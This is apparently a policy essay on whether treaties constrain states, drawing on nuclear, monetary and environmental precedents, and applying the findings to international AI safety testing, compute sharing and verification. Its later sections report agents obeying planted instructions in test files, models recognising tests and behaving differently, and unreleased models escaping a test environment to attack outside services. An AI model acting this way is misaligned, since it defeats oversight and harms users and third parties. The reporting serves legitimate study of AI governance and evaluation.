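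Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. Inspectors also missed some cheating. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member, had been working on a bomb at undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency had mostly checked the material that governments reported, and in 1997 it introduced a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look for what governments leave out.

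### Whether civil nuclear help spread the bomb

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that India was part of a pattern. Civil nuclear help gives a country trained engineers and equipment with military uses, which makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to try. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced military threats. South Africa, for example, received an American research reactor and training in the 1960s and began building bombs in the 1970s.

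Critics replied in the same journal in 2010. Matthew Kroenig, who studies exports of the most dangerous nuclear technology, argued that bomb designs and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium help a country get a bomb much more than ordinary reactors and training do. Christoph Bluth thought Fuhrmann had cause and effect reversed, because governments that want a bomb for security will seek out civil technology as a route to it.

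Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argues that nuclear energy programmes also create political obstacles to seeking weapons. A country with nuclear power stations depends on foreign suppliers, who can punish it for seeking weapons, and it attracts more attention from foreign intelligence agencies. Miller finds that countries with energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue a bomb. He studies energy programmes, whereas Fuhrmann studies civil nuclear agreements, which many countries signed without ever building a power station.

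Part of the disagreement is over how much a small risk matters. Suppose help raises a country's chance of starting a weapons programme from 1% to 3% (invented figures). Fuhrmann could rightly say that the risk had tripled, and his critics could rightly say that 97% of recipients started no programme. Bluth's objection is harder to answer, because suppliers did not choose who received reactors at random, and a government's early interest in a bomb may leave no record. The two sides are closer on Kroenig's point than they look, since even Fuhrmann's critics accept that some kinds of help are dangerous.

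International supervision does not remove the problem. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the technical projects that the IAEA itself runs for its members and found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to seek weapons.

Kroenig's distinction suggests that governments should treat some kinds of shared AI work differently from others. Tests for dangerous abilities do not help anyone train a larger model, but shared compute or training software can, which makes it closer to an enrichment plant. The timing of conditions also matters. Canada could have demanded inspections before it delivered India's reactor, but once the reactor was running, Canada could only cut off further help, as it did after India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

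## Statistical studies of treaties

Eleven past cases cannot show how much treaties usually change what states do. For a more general answer, political scientists compare many states or many treaties. These studies all face the same difficulty because states choose which treaties to sign. A government that already intends to do what a treaty requires has little reason to refuse it. Members may therefore behave better than outsiders even if the treaty changes nothing.

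Suppose 60 of 100 states lack the chips for a training run above an agreed threshold, and the other 40 might attempt one. If only the 60 sign the treaty, every member complies, but the treaty has not prevented any runs. Researchers call this the selection problem.

### Compliance with undemanding treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used the selection problem to argue against scholars they called the managerial school. These scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties although almost nobody punishes violations, and concluded that governments should deal with lapses through clearer rules, technical help and more openness, not penalties.

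Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals and then hears no more mistakes at its concerts than at a rival district's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

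They illustrate the link between depth and punishment with two countries that promise each other lower tariffs. Each gains by cheating while the other keeps its promise, and as the promised cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The threat of suspending cooperation for two periods supports a 5% cut, but even the threat of ending cooperation permanently supports a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose.

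The evidence comes from selected cases. Several American–Soviet arms agreements demanded little. SALT II, for example, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The treaties signed around the end of the Cold War made real cuts with little enforcement, but the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would otherwise have built. In trade, enforcement grew as agreements became more demanding. Members of the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) used sanctions only once, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

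Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. They also class the Montreal Protocol as shallow, arguing that most of the emission cuts came before ratification. This judgement fits the weak first limit better than the complete phase-out the parties adopted soon afterwards. A treaty can start shallow and become deep, and a count of violations in its early years will not show whether that will happen.

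### The dispute over an IMF obligation

The most careful argument about selection concerns a monetary treaty. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as imports. The Fund does not reward states for accepting or punish them for refusing, and states that accept cannot formally withdraw the promise.

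Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that promising not to restrict payments made states up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict them, after controlling for economic conditions. In her view, a government that makes this promise damages its reputation with investors if it breaks it.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. States that had signed restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and states that had not did so in 76%. But much of the change came before signature. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years beforehand. In those years they already behaved like members.

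Von Stein thought that some governments had come to believe in open markets, or wanted good standing with the Fund, and that this led them both to sign and to comply. No data set records these motives, so the method has to account for them indirectly. A state's inclination to sign is θ + wγ + μ, where θ is a starting level, w is the measured conditions, γ is their weights, and μ is everything unmeasured. Its inclination to restrict payments has the same form, α + xβ + ε, with ε as the unmeasured part. If μ and ε are unrelated, an ordinary comparison of members with outsiders correctly estimates the treaty's effect. If governments with a high μ tend to have a low ε, part of the effect that the comparison attributes to the treaty is due to their motives instead.

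Among signatories, von Stein estimated the correlation between the two at −0.53, which is strong evidence of selection. Among non-signatories it was −0.34, but this could be due to chance. After correcting for both correlations, the promise reduced the likelihood of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a state's first year without them, and had almost no effect later. By these estimates, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect found using the ordinary method.

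Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. The governments that sign are those that intend to comply, but a later crisis may tempt them to break their promise, and having signed could then hold them back. Some may also have lifted restrictions because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the changes they made before signing.

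Simmons and Hopkins also found a statistical error. Von Stein's equation for signing included a marker for the years after signature, which only signatories can have, so the marker predicts signing perfectly. Estimates from such a model do not converge on the true value, however much data it has. They then changed one assumption at a time to see what had lowered the estimate.

| Analysis | Estimated fall in the likelihood of restrictions, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
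|---|---|---|
| Simmons's original form of model | 26 | 20 to 32 |
| The same, with a slightly different curve (probit instead of logit) | 22 | 17 to 27 |
| Simmons's model with von Stein's way of handling time | 12.4 | 8 to 17 |
| Von Stein's model with the correction for selection switched off | 16.4 | 2.6 to 30.8 |
| Von Stein's model with the correction on | 12.9 | −3.5 to 28.5 |
| Matched countries, one year after signing | 24.2 | 3.9 to 43.1 |

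Every row except the last describes states one year after their most recent restriction. Correcting for selection lowers the estimate by only 3.5 points. Most of the difference between the two sides comes from a technical choice about how to account for the time since a state last restricted payments.

For the last row, Simmons and Hopkins paired signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar over the previous four years. They matched countries on past restrictions and on signs of political will, such as GATT membership and openness to foreign capital. They found partners for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories with enough data. The remaining third had no close counterpart, so the estimate does not cover them. Matching also assumes that the partners did not differ in any important way that went unmeasured, which is the point in dispute.

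Article VIII probably constrains governments somewhat. Even the smallest estimates imply that, a year after a country's last restrictions, signing cuts the likelihood of new ones from 24% to 11%. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. Investors also soon notice when a country blocks payments, whereas a government could hope to hide a training run.

How states come to sign is also relevant to the order of AI agreements. Fund officials meet each member every year, encourage it to remove its restrictions, and usually urge it to sign only once it has done so, which puts cooperation before the binding commitment. Von Stein concludes that the Fund does more good by creating the conditions for compliance, and by keeping out states that are not ready, than through the legal promise. However, every state in the sample belonged to the Fund, so the data cannot show how many would have removed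 their restrictions without the annual meetings.

### A synthesis of 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to combine all the quantitative research on whether treaties work. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. They pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

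Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Some effects were the opposite of those intended, including an increase in child labour. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaking them will have few consequences. In Kydd's model, signing such a treaty is weak evidence that a government can be trusted, because untrustworthy governments can easily sign too.

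Hoffman and colleagues found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only feature negotiators could add to make a treaty more effective. In a brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report no link between effectiveness and clauses on complaints, oversight or transparency. The managerial school recommended these clauses, and most cooperative arrangements on AI contain little else.

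The finding on enforcement is a correlation, and governments that accept penalties in a treaty may be the ones that expected to comply. The correlation could also understate the benefit of penalties if negotiators reserve them for problems where cheating is especially tempting. The 224 evaluations are not a random sample, since there are over 250,000 treaties and researchers tend to study those with good data. The evaluations also cover subjects as different as child labour, trade flows and arms races, so their average is a weak guide to any one of them.

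For AI, the synthesis's result on oversight is better evidence against reporting that has no consequences than against inspection. In Gan's model, inspection deters a breakout only because the other country restarts its own training when it learns of one. An inspection clause may therefore have no effect by itself but be essential when a rival is ready to respond. The treaty need not mention that response, so a study that codes treaties by their clauses would not capture it.

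### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Researchers have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) more closely than any other security treaty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few states have tried to build nuclear weapons, and those that did kept the dates secret, so a study's result can change if historians revise when one or two programmes began.

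Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the strongest attempt to deal with selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They calculated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that members had a 1.14% yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, about one-sixth of the 6.65% for non-members.

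CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far but does not treat it as proof. Countries that secretly want a bomb will hide the evidence, so no model can match countries on that desire. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result. The desire for a bomb might well have an effect that large, because it is the factor that matters most in this comparison.

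Selection and constraint can also work in sequence. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons may join a nonproliferation treaty, and a later government may want them. The new leaders would then have to expel inspectors, which would alert other countries to their plans. An AI limit could constrain later governments in the same way if states signed while their leaders were willing. This would favour signing early, provided that other states would notice a withdrawal and have enough time to act.

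Fuhrmann and Li (2008), in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied why countries ratify treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of a region, and found only limited support for the idea that they seek reputational or moral benefits. Reputation therefore seems a weak reason for a reluctant state to sign, though it could still restrain a state once it has joined, as Simmons argues and as Finke expects for AI.

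### Demanding treaties and how many states join

Many scholars assume that the more a treaty demands, the fewer states will join. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested this on more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "depth versus participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). They split depth into separate features and used statistical models to see how each related to ratification.

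Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, as the usual view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement clauses did not seem to deter them. Treaties that offered assistance attracted considerably more members, and dispute settlement procedures also tended to increase membership. Negotiators may therefore not have to choose between wide membership and enforceability.

Selection is a problem here too, because drafters leave out clauses that they know important countries would reject, so the penalties in a final text are those that governments could tolerate. The number of members is also a poor measure of success for a limit on frontier training, because most of that training takes place in two countries.

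With that caution, the result favours a combined bargain over a vague first agreement. It suggests that access to compute or a share of the benefits could persuade countries behind the leaders to join, and that inspections and penalties would not necessarily deter them. However, a precise compute threshold is the kind of specific obligation that deterred countries. Assistance is unlikely to sway the two leaders much, since each already has its own developers and chips.

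### Clauses that let states adjust or leave

Barbara Koremenos asked why treaties contain the clauses they do. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. Her team recorded how long each agreement was to last, whether states could suspend their obligations or withdraw, how the parties would monitor compliance, and what problem it addressed.

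She found that an agreement's clauses broadly suit the problem it addresses. When governments are unsure how an agreement will turn out, they more often limit its duration or include an escape clause, which suspends an obligation in stated circumstances. When they have reason to cheat, they more often provide for settling disputes and punishing violations. Her random sample is an advantage over studies of famous treaties because it includes routine agreements that get little attention.

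If this pattern holds, governments facing a new technology would prefer a short, renewable limit to a permanent one. But Koremenos studied what states write into agreements, not what happens afterwards. If agreements with escape clauses last longer, the clauses may be the cause, or states may add them mainly to agreements they already want to keep. Her sample also includes only concluded agreements, so it cannot show which clauses would have made failed talks succeed.

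Koremenos and Allison Nau looked more closely at withdrawal in *Exit, No Exit* (2010), which supplies the 86 agreements that Finke uses to judge notice periods for AI. They compared the terms for leaving, including how much notice states must give and whether they have to wait some years after joining. They treat these terms as deliberate choices that depend on the problem each agreement addresses. The comparison shows what negotiators regard as normal, but without records of when states left, or wanted to leave but stayed, it cannot show that longer notice keeps members in.

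### Why states rarely limit arms at all

The studies above start from existing treaties, while Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why there are so few agreements to limit weapons, even though arms races cost both sides a great deal. They blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but what they see may also help the other side attack or gain an advantage. If inspectors need to see more than a state can safely reveal, no agreement is possible, even if both states would prefer one.

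They developed this argument formally and then examined Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. By their count, these three contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases are important, but there are only three, and historians can interpret the governments' motives in more than one way. For example, a leader who objects to spying may be using it as an excuse to keep a weapon.

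Gan's model includes a similar trade-off, because a country accepts monitoring only up to a certain burden. Coe and Vaynman give a reason why that burden could be high between rivals even if the inspections cost little money. An inspector in a frontier data centre might learn how a company trains its models, find weaknesses that help someone steal the weights, or map the site for sabotage. A list of buildings and their electricity use would reveal much less. Countries are therefore more likely to accept monitoring of a cap on chips or computation than of restrictions on research, which nobody could check without learning what the researchers know.

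Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added the problem of civilian uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They rated modern weapons technologies on distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, which is how deeply a technology has spread through a country's armed forces and civilian economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look at a highly integrated technology exposes many unrelated secrets, so cooperation is hardest when a technology has both problems.

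General-purpose AI seems to belong in that worst group, because the same models and data centres can serve companies and armies. These ratings involve judgement, however, and each category contains so few agreements that reclassifying one or two cases could matter. A technology may also move between groups. AI will become more integrated as armies and companies rely on it more, which is another reason to think delay makes a limit harder to reach.

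The design of the limit can avoid part of the difficulty. If a treaty caps all large training runs, inspectors do not need to know whether a model is military or civilian. Negotiators did something similar in the 1970s when they limited peaceful nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapons tests. Inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary use, and the parties would give up more because the cap would also rule out large civilian models. Integration is harder to avoid, since the inspectors would be working inside buildings that hold other people's secrets.

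This gives some support to doing shared technical work before a limit, but only work that makes the limit easier to check without exposing much else about a site. Engineers could make agreement easier by building a device that confirms how much computation a site has used and reveals nothing else. Seismometers were similarly unintrusive, because they recorded explosions from thousands of kilometres away. Visits and detailed exchanges could make agreement harder if they expose a site without making a later limit easier to check.

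### What a test of order would need

None of these studies compares framework conventions with treaties that contained limits from the start, so none tests which order works better. The protocol for one systematic review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, sets out comparisons of treaties by policy area, strength of enforcement and number of parties, among other factors. Researchers could start from such reviews and code the same treaties by whether shared work or a binding limit came first.

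Coding the treaties would not be simple. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how members of the World Health Organization's framework convention on tobacco adopted a protocol against illicit trade in 2012 that took effect in 2018. But the protocol added to obligations that the convention already contained. A researcher would have to record when each treaty first imposed a burdensome obligation, whatever the treaty's title.

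A researcher would have to sample problems instead of treaties. The sample should include early cooperation that never led to talks on a limit, which the six historical cases leave out, and failed attempts to negotiate one. For each attempt, the researcher would need the dates of the shared work and of the first limit, what governments would have given up under the limit, and how much they trusted each other beforehand, which would be the hardest to measure.

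A study would need separate measures of whether states sign an agreement, whether it changes their behaviour, and whether it lasts. To judge the effect on behaviour, the study should compare behaviour with its earlier trend, as *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* does for cigarette consumption. That evaluation also separates the decision to adopt the treaty from the tobacco policies it recommends, which can work without a treaty. A study of whether AI safety cooperation should come before binding limits would likewise have to separate the cooperation from the limits, and follow each agreement long enough to see whether it survived a change of government.

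The other obstacle is sample size. If, hypothetically, 20% of attempts produced a binding limit without earlier cooperation and 40% did with it, a researcher would need about 80 attempts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Environmental diplomacy may offer that many. Rival powers have seldom tried to limit a technology that both considered decisive, so a statistical study would have to rely mostly on cases involving states with much less to fear from each other.

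## Joint testing, information exchange and shared compute since 2023

Since the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments have tested models together, pooled scientific evidence and shared some compute. None of this has yet led states to accept a binding limit on frontier training, but some of it could help them write such a limit or check compliance with it.

### How the institutes test together

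In November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their founding statement (Government of Canada, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), the members describe themselves as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The United States and Britain are members, but China is not.

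Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a trial run that the American, British and Singaporean institutes had just finished. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. They used familiar public tests because they wanted to compare their methods, not to learn anything new about the model.

| Institute | School maths problems, % correct | Reading test, score out of 100 |
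|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

Singapore's low first score in maths was a technical error. When the teams compared code and records, they found they had extracted answers from the model's text differently and had allowed it different amounts of room to reason. The gap in reading arose because the American team chose to tell the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American and British scores differ by more than 20 times the margin of error that either team reported, because those margins account only for chance and exclude differences in method.

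Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists no American body among the participants, and none took part in the third exercise either.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Seah and colleagues gave each agent 156 tasks per language. Some tasks involved plain wrongdoing, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to a risk, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or a batch of tweets that included a password. The tools only simulated their effects.

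Averaged across languages, the larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%. Some results had reached about 99% in the second exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation. But the new scores combine dangerous behaviour with incompetence, because agents also failed if they refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if they could not use the tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

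Some agents also recognised that the setting was artificial. One created a false identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly. If agents behave differently when they recognise a test, their scores are a poor guide to how they will behave outside tests.

Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two other models. Seah and colleagues found that faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities. The AI Office's part, described in the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), matters because the Office also enforces the EU's AI law and could use a shared testing method to do so.

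The work has since continued on a smaller scale, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart studying how agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026).

### Whether a test score could trigger a limit

A treaty that prohibited models scoring above 80 on the reading test from the 2024 trial would have banned Llama 3.1 based on the American result, but not on the British or Singaporean results.

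With 156 tasks, each run once, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way from chance alone, so inspectors could not tell whether such a model was above or below a legal standard of 50%. Cutting the margin to two points would take about 2,400 tasks in each language, and the extra tasks would not remove differences in method.

Governments could write the testing method into the treaty, so that every institute used the same prompts, tools and computing time. But developers could then prepare their models for the test, and better prompting techniques would soon make the official score understate what a model could do.

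The network has made some progress on comparability. Its members completed their first guide to good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and record what happened. It is meant for independent evaluators and does not cover what a government should do about a bad result.

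Members also disagree about whether evaluators should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists this question as unsettled, though it reports agreement that evaluators should state their purpose, estimate their uncertainty and let others repeat their work. A legal threshold would need a risk model, because without one a government could not explain why the limit should fall at one test score rather than another.

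Joint tests seem better suited to a cruder trigger. A treaty could name a few acts, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and apply once one institute got a model to perform one of them and another repeated the result. A success proves the model has the ability, whichever prompt produced it, so the institutes would not need to agree on an average score. They could still miss an ability that nobody had drawn out. A positive result might also lead to consultations, as slight breaches did under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, instead of stopping work automatically.

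All three exercises tested finished models. Such a test can delay a model's release or the next training run, but it cannot prevent the run that produced the model. A limit on training would need checks during the run, with far more access to the developer's systems than the network has had.

### Access to new models

The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The founding statement referred to minimising harm, whereas the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* puts more weight on measurement and on public trust as a condition for AI adoption. The United States had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, so the narrower aims may have helped keep it in the network. They also make the network a less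 likely place for governments to discuss limits.

Britain and the United States cooperated more closely than the wider network did, because they tested models together before release. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* cites their institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 as an example of real collaboration.

The American and British institutes have each since made their own agreements with developers. CAISI, the American institute, signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and it does some of the testing in classified settings. Microsoft made a similar agreement with the British institute,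 according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. These national tests produce the most important evidence for setting a limit, but governments share it less than any other evidence.

Britain's access to unreleased American models proved fragile in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting any organisation outside the United States test it. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays reporting by Politico, the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Britain had tested another new model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

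After the administration dropped its request in October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

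Britain and the United States are close allies that share intelligence, so the kind of mistrust Kydd describes can't explain the interruption. Britain had no right of access to the models, only voluntary agreements with the companies. A binding limit that relied on foreign testers would have to give them a right of access that neither a company nor its government could suspend.

### Scientific reports and incident notices

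The most widely supported exchange is a review of published research. After Bletchley, Britain organised the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, as did the EU and the UN. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the work.

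In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a second body, a scientific panel of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, to publish yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first two meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it.

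Reports like these can help governments argue from the same facts, which would be useful if they were negotiating where to set a threshold. However, the experts depend mainly on published work, while companies and national institutes hold the best evidence about unreleased models. It is also hard for a yearly review to keep up with developers who release new models every few months. With no agreed limit to review, the AI panels have less influence than the expert panels under the Montreal Protocol, whose parties had already accepted a limit and could tighten it after each review.

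Incident reports are quicker and more specific. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. IFP notes that Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar and found three cases. OpenAI's disclosure thus led Anthropic to find a problem it had missed. Governments could hope for the same benefit from exchanges such as the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September.

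Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet. To exchange incident reports, governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and whom to tell. With agreed definitions, they could also write a limit that tightens after a certain number of serious incidents. But a government that expected a report to lead to a tighter limit would have a reason to withhold it. The Soviet reports under the Biological Weapons Convention show how unreliable unchecked declarations can be.

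### What rivals can share safely

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, looks for safety work that would not help a rival. It considers four risks: shared work could advance the whole frontier, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

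| Area of work | Examples | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security, or a rival builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Common definitions of incidents, standards for protecting model weights | Governments push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computing clusters | Developers use it to build stronger models, or a partner tampers with it |
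| Evaluation | Joint tests, common benchmarks | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also improve it, and tests for cyberattacks can reveal secrets |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" identifies verification and protocols as the easier areas for rivals, without ruling out evaluations and infrastructure. Verification usually confirms something the owner has already declared, such as the amount of compute in a data centre, so it need not teach anyone how to build a better model. Evaluators, by contrast, try to find out what a model can do, and the instructions that raise its score can also improve its performance for everyone. "Think step by step" began as such an instruction, and some developers have since built it into their products.

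Governments have shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. A technique for keeping an AI model from copying itself without permission might also be safe to share if it revealed little about how the model works.

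The paper assesses risk and leaves the benefits for later research. Some work, such as a vague protocol, might be safe to share only because it achieves little. Verification can be both low-risk and useful, since Gan's model implies that cheaper monitoring would prolong a pause more than any other factor it considers. Yet all three of the network's exercises were evaluations among friendly governments. IFP proposes that the network's members work with China on verification and on guidelines for managing risk.

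The paper also distinguishes the software that runs a test from the questions and prompting techniques. In joint testing, rivals could share the software without sharing the rest. In a paper that the AI Security Institute summarises, Canada's institute similarly recommends that evaluators fully explain their purpose and method but withhold the test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with the methods for getting round a model's safeguards.

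American and Chinese researchers cooperate more than their governments do. They write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 American work on AI safety has had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Politics can disrupt this cooperation too. In March 2026, several Chinese scientific societies announced a boycott of a leading AI conference that had cited an American sanctions list to bar some Chinese scholars (People's Daily's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*).

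### Shared compute

Most publicly funded compute serves a single country or region. The American government's NAIRR pilot gives academic researchers access to computing power, and the EU's AI factories offer researchers and small companies time on supercomputers. The arrangement between Britain and Canada is unusual because it gives a foreign safety institute a share of a national facility.

Safety researchers need large computing clusters to study large models, and the same clusters can train such models. A thousand H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed in practice, would complete roughly 10^24 FLOP in a month, the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit a training run. Under a limit that strict, even a modest shared cluster would need the same monitoring as a company's data centre.

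Bucknall and colleagues suggest that several governments could build a cluster together and use it to test devices that confirm what the chips are doing. Each government could attack the devices to see whether they worked before relying on them elsewhere. This use of shared compute would contribute more directly than any other to a limit on frontier development.

Supporters of a joint laboratory often point to CERN, the European centre for particle physics, or to the International Space Station. ITER, the international fusion project, is a less encouraging precedent because it is nine years behind schedule and private companies may overtake it. If they do, fusion researchers will lose only time, but an AI laboratory meant to make frontier models safely would fail in its main purpose if private developers overtook it, unless governments had already restrained those developers.

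Some offers promise poorer countries a share of AI's benefits. China opened the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Its members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and in November China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. People's Daily's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson linking the organisation to capacity building. A separate UN-promoted network of training centres began work the same month. At its launch a Chinese diplomat called for help with training people and applying AI in developing countries (Xinhua, *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network*, 2026).

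As their sponsors describe these schemes, no recipient promises to restrain its own frontier training in return. Exchanging compute for restraint is still only proposed, in plans such as *Chips for Peace*. One reason may be that sponsors compete for partners, and a sponsor that demanded restraint could lose members to one that did not. UA.News reports that the Shanghai organisation is seen as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains.

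Most recipients could not train a frontier model now, so they would give up little by making a promise. They might give up much more in ten years, when they have their own engineers and data centres. India's reactor suggests that suppliers should ask for the promise before they deliver.

### From company promises to law

The dispute over what should come first also exists within countries, where companies have made voluntary promises and governments have passed laws. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models for serious dangers before release. Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made part of this mandatory by requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results.

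IFP records that officials used emergency powers to collect the information in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalised it. The federal reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, but the voluntary tests continued under agreements that his officials had renegotiated.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers from several countries, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, define intolerable levels of risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. This was on paper a conditional limit on training, but each company set its own levels and judged its own compliance. Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate national commitments later that year.

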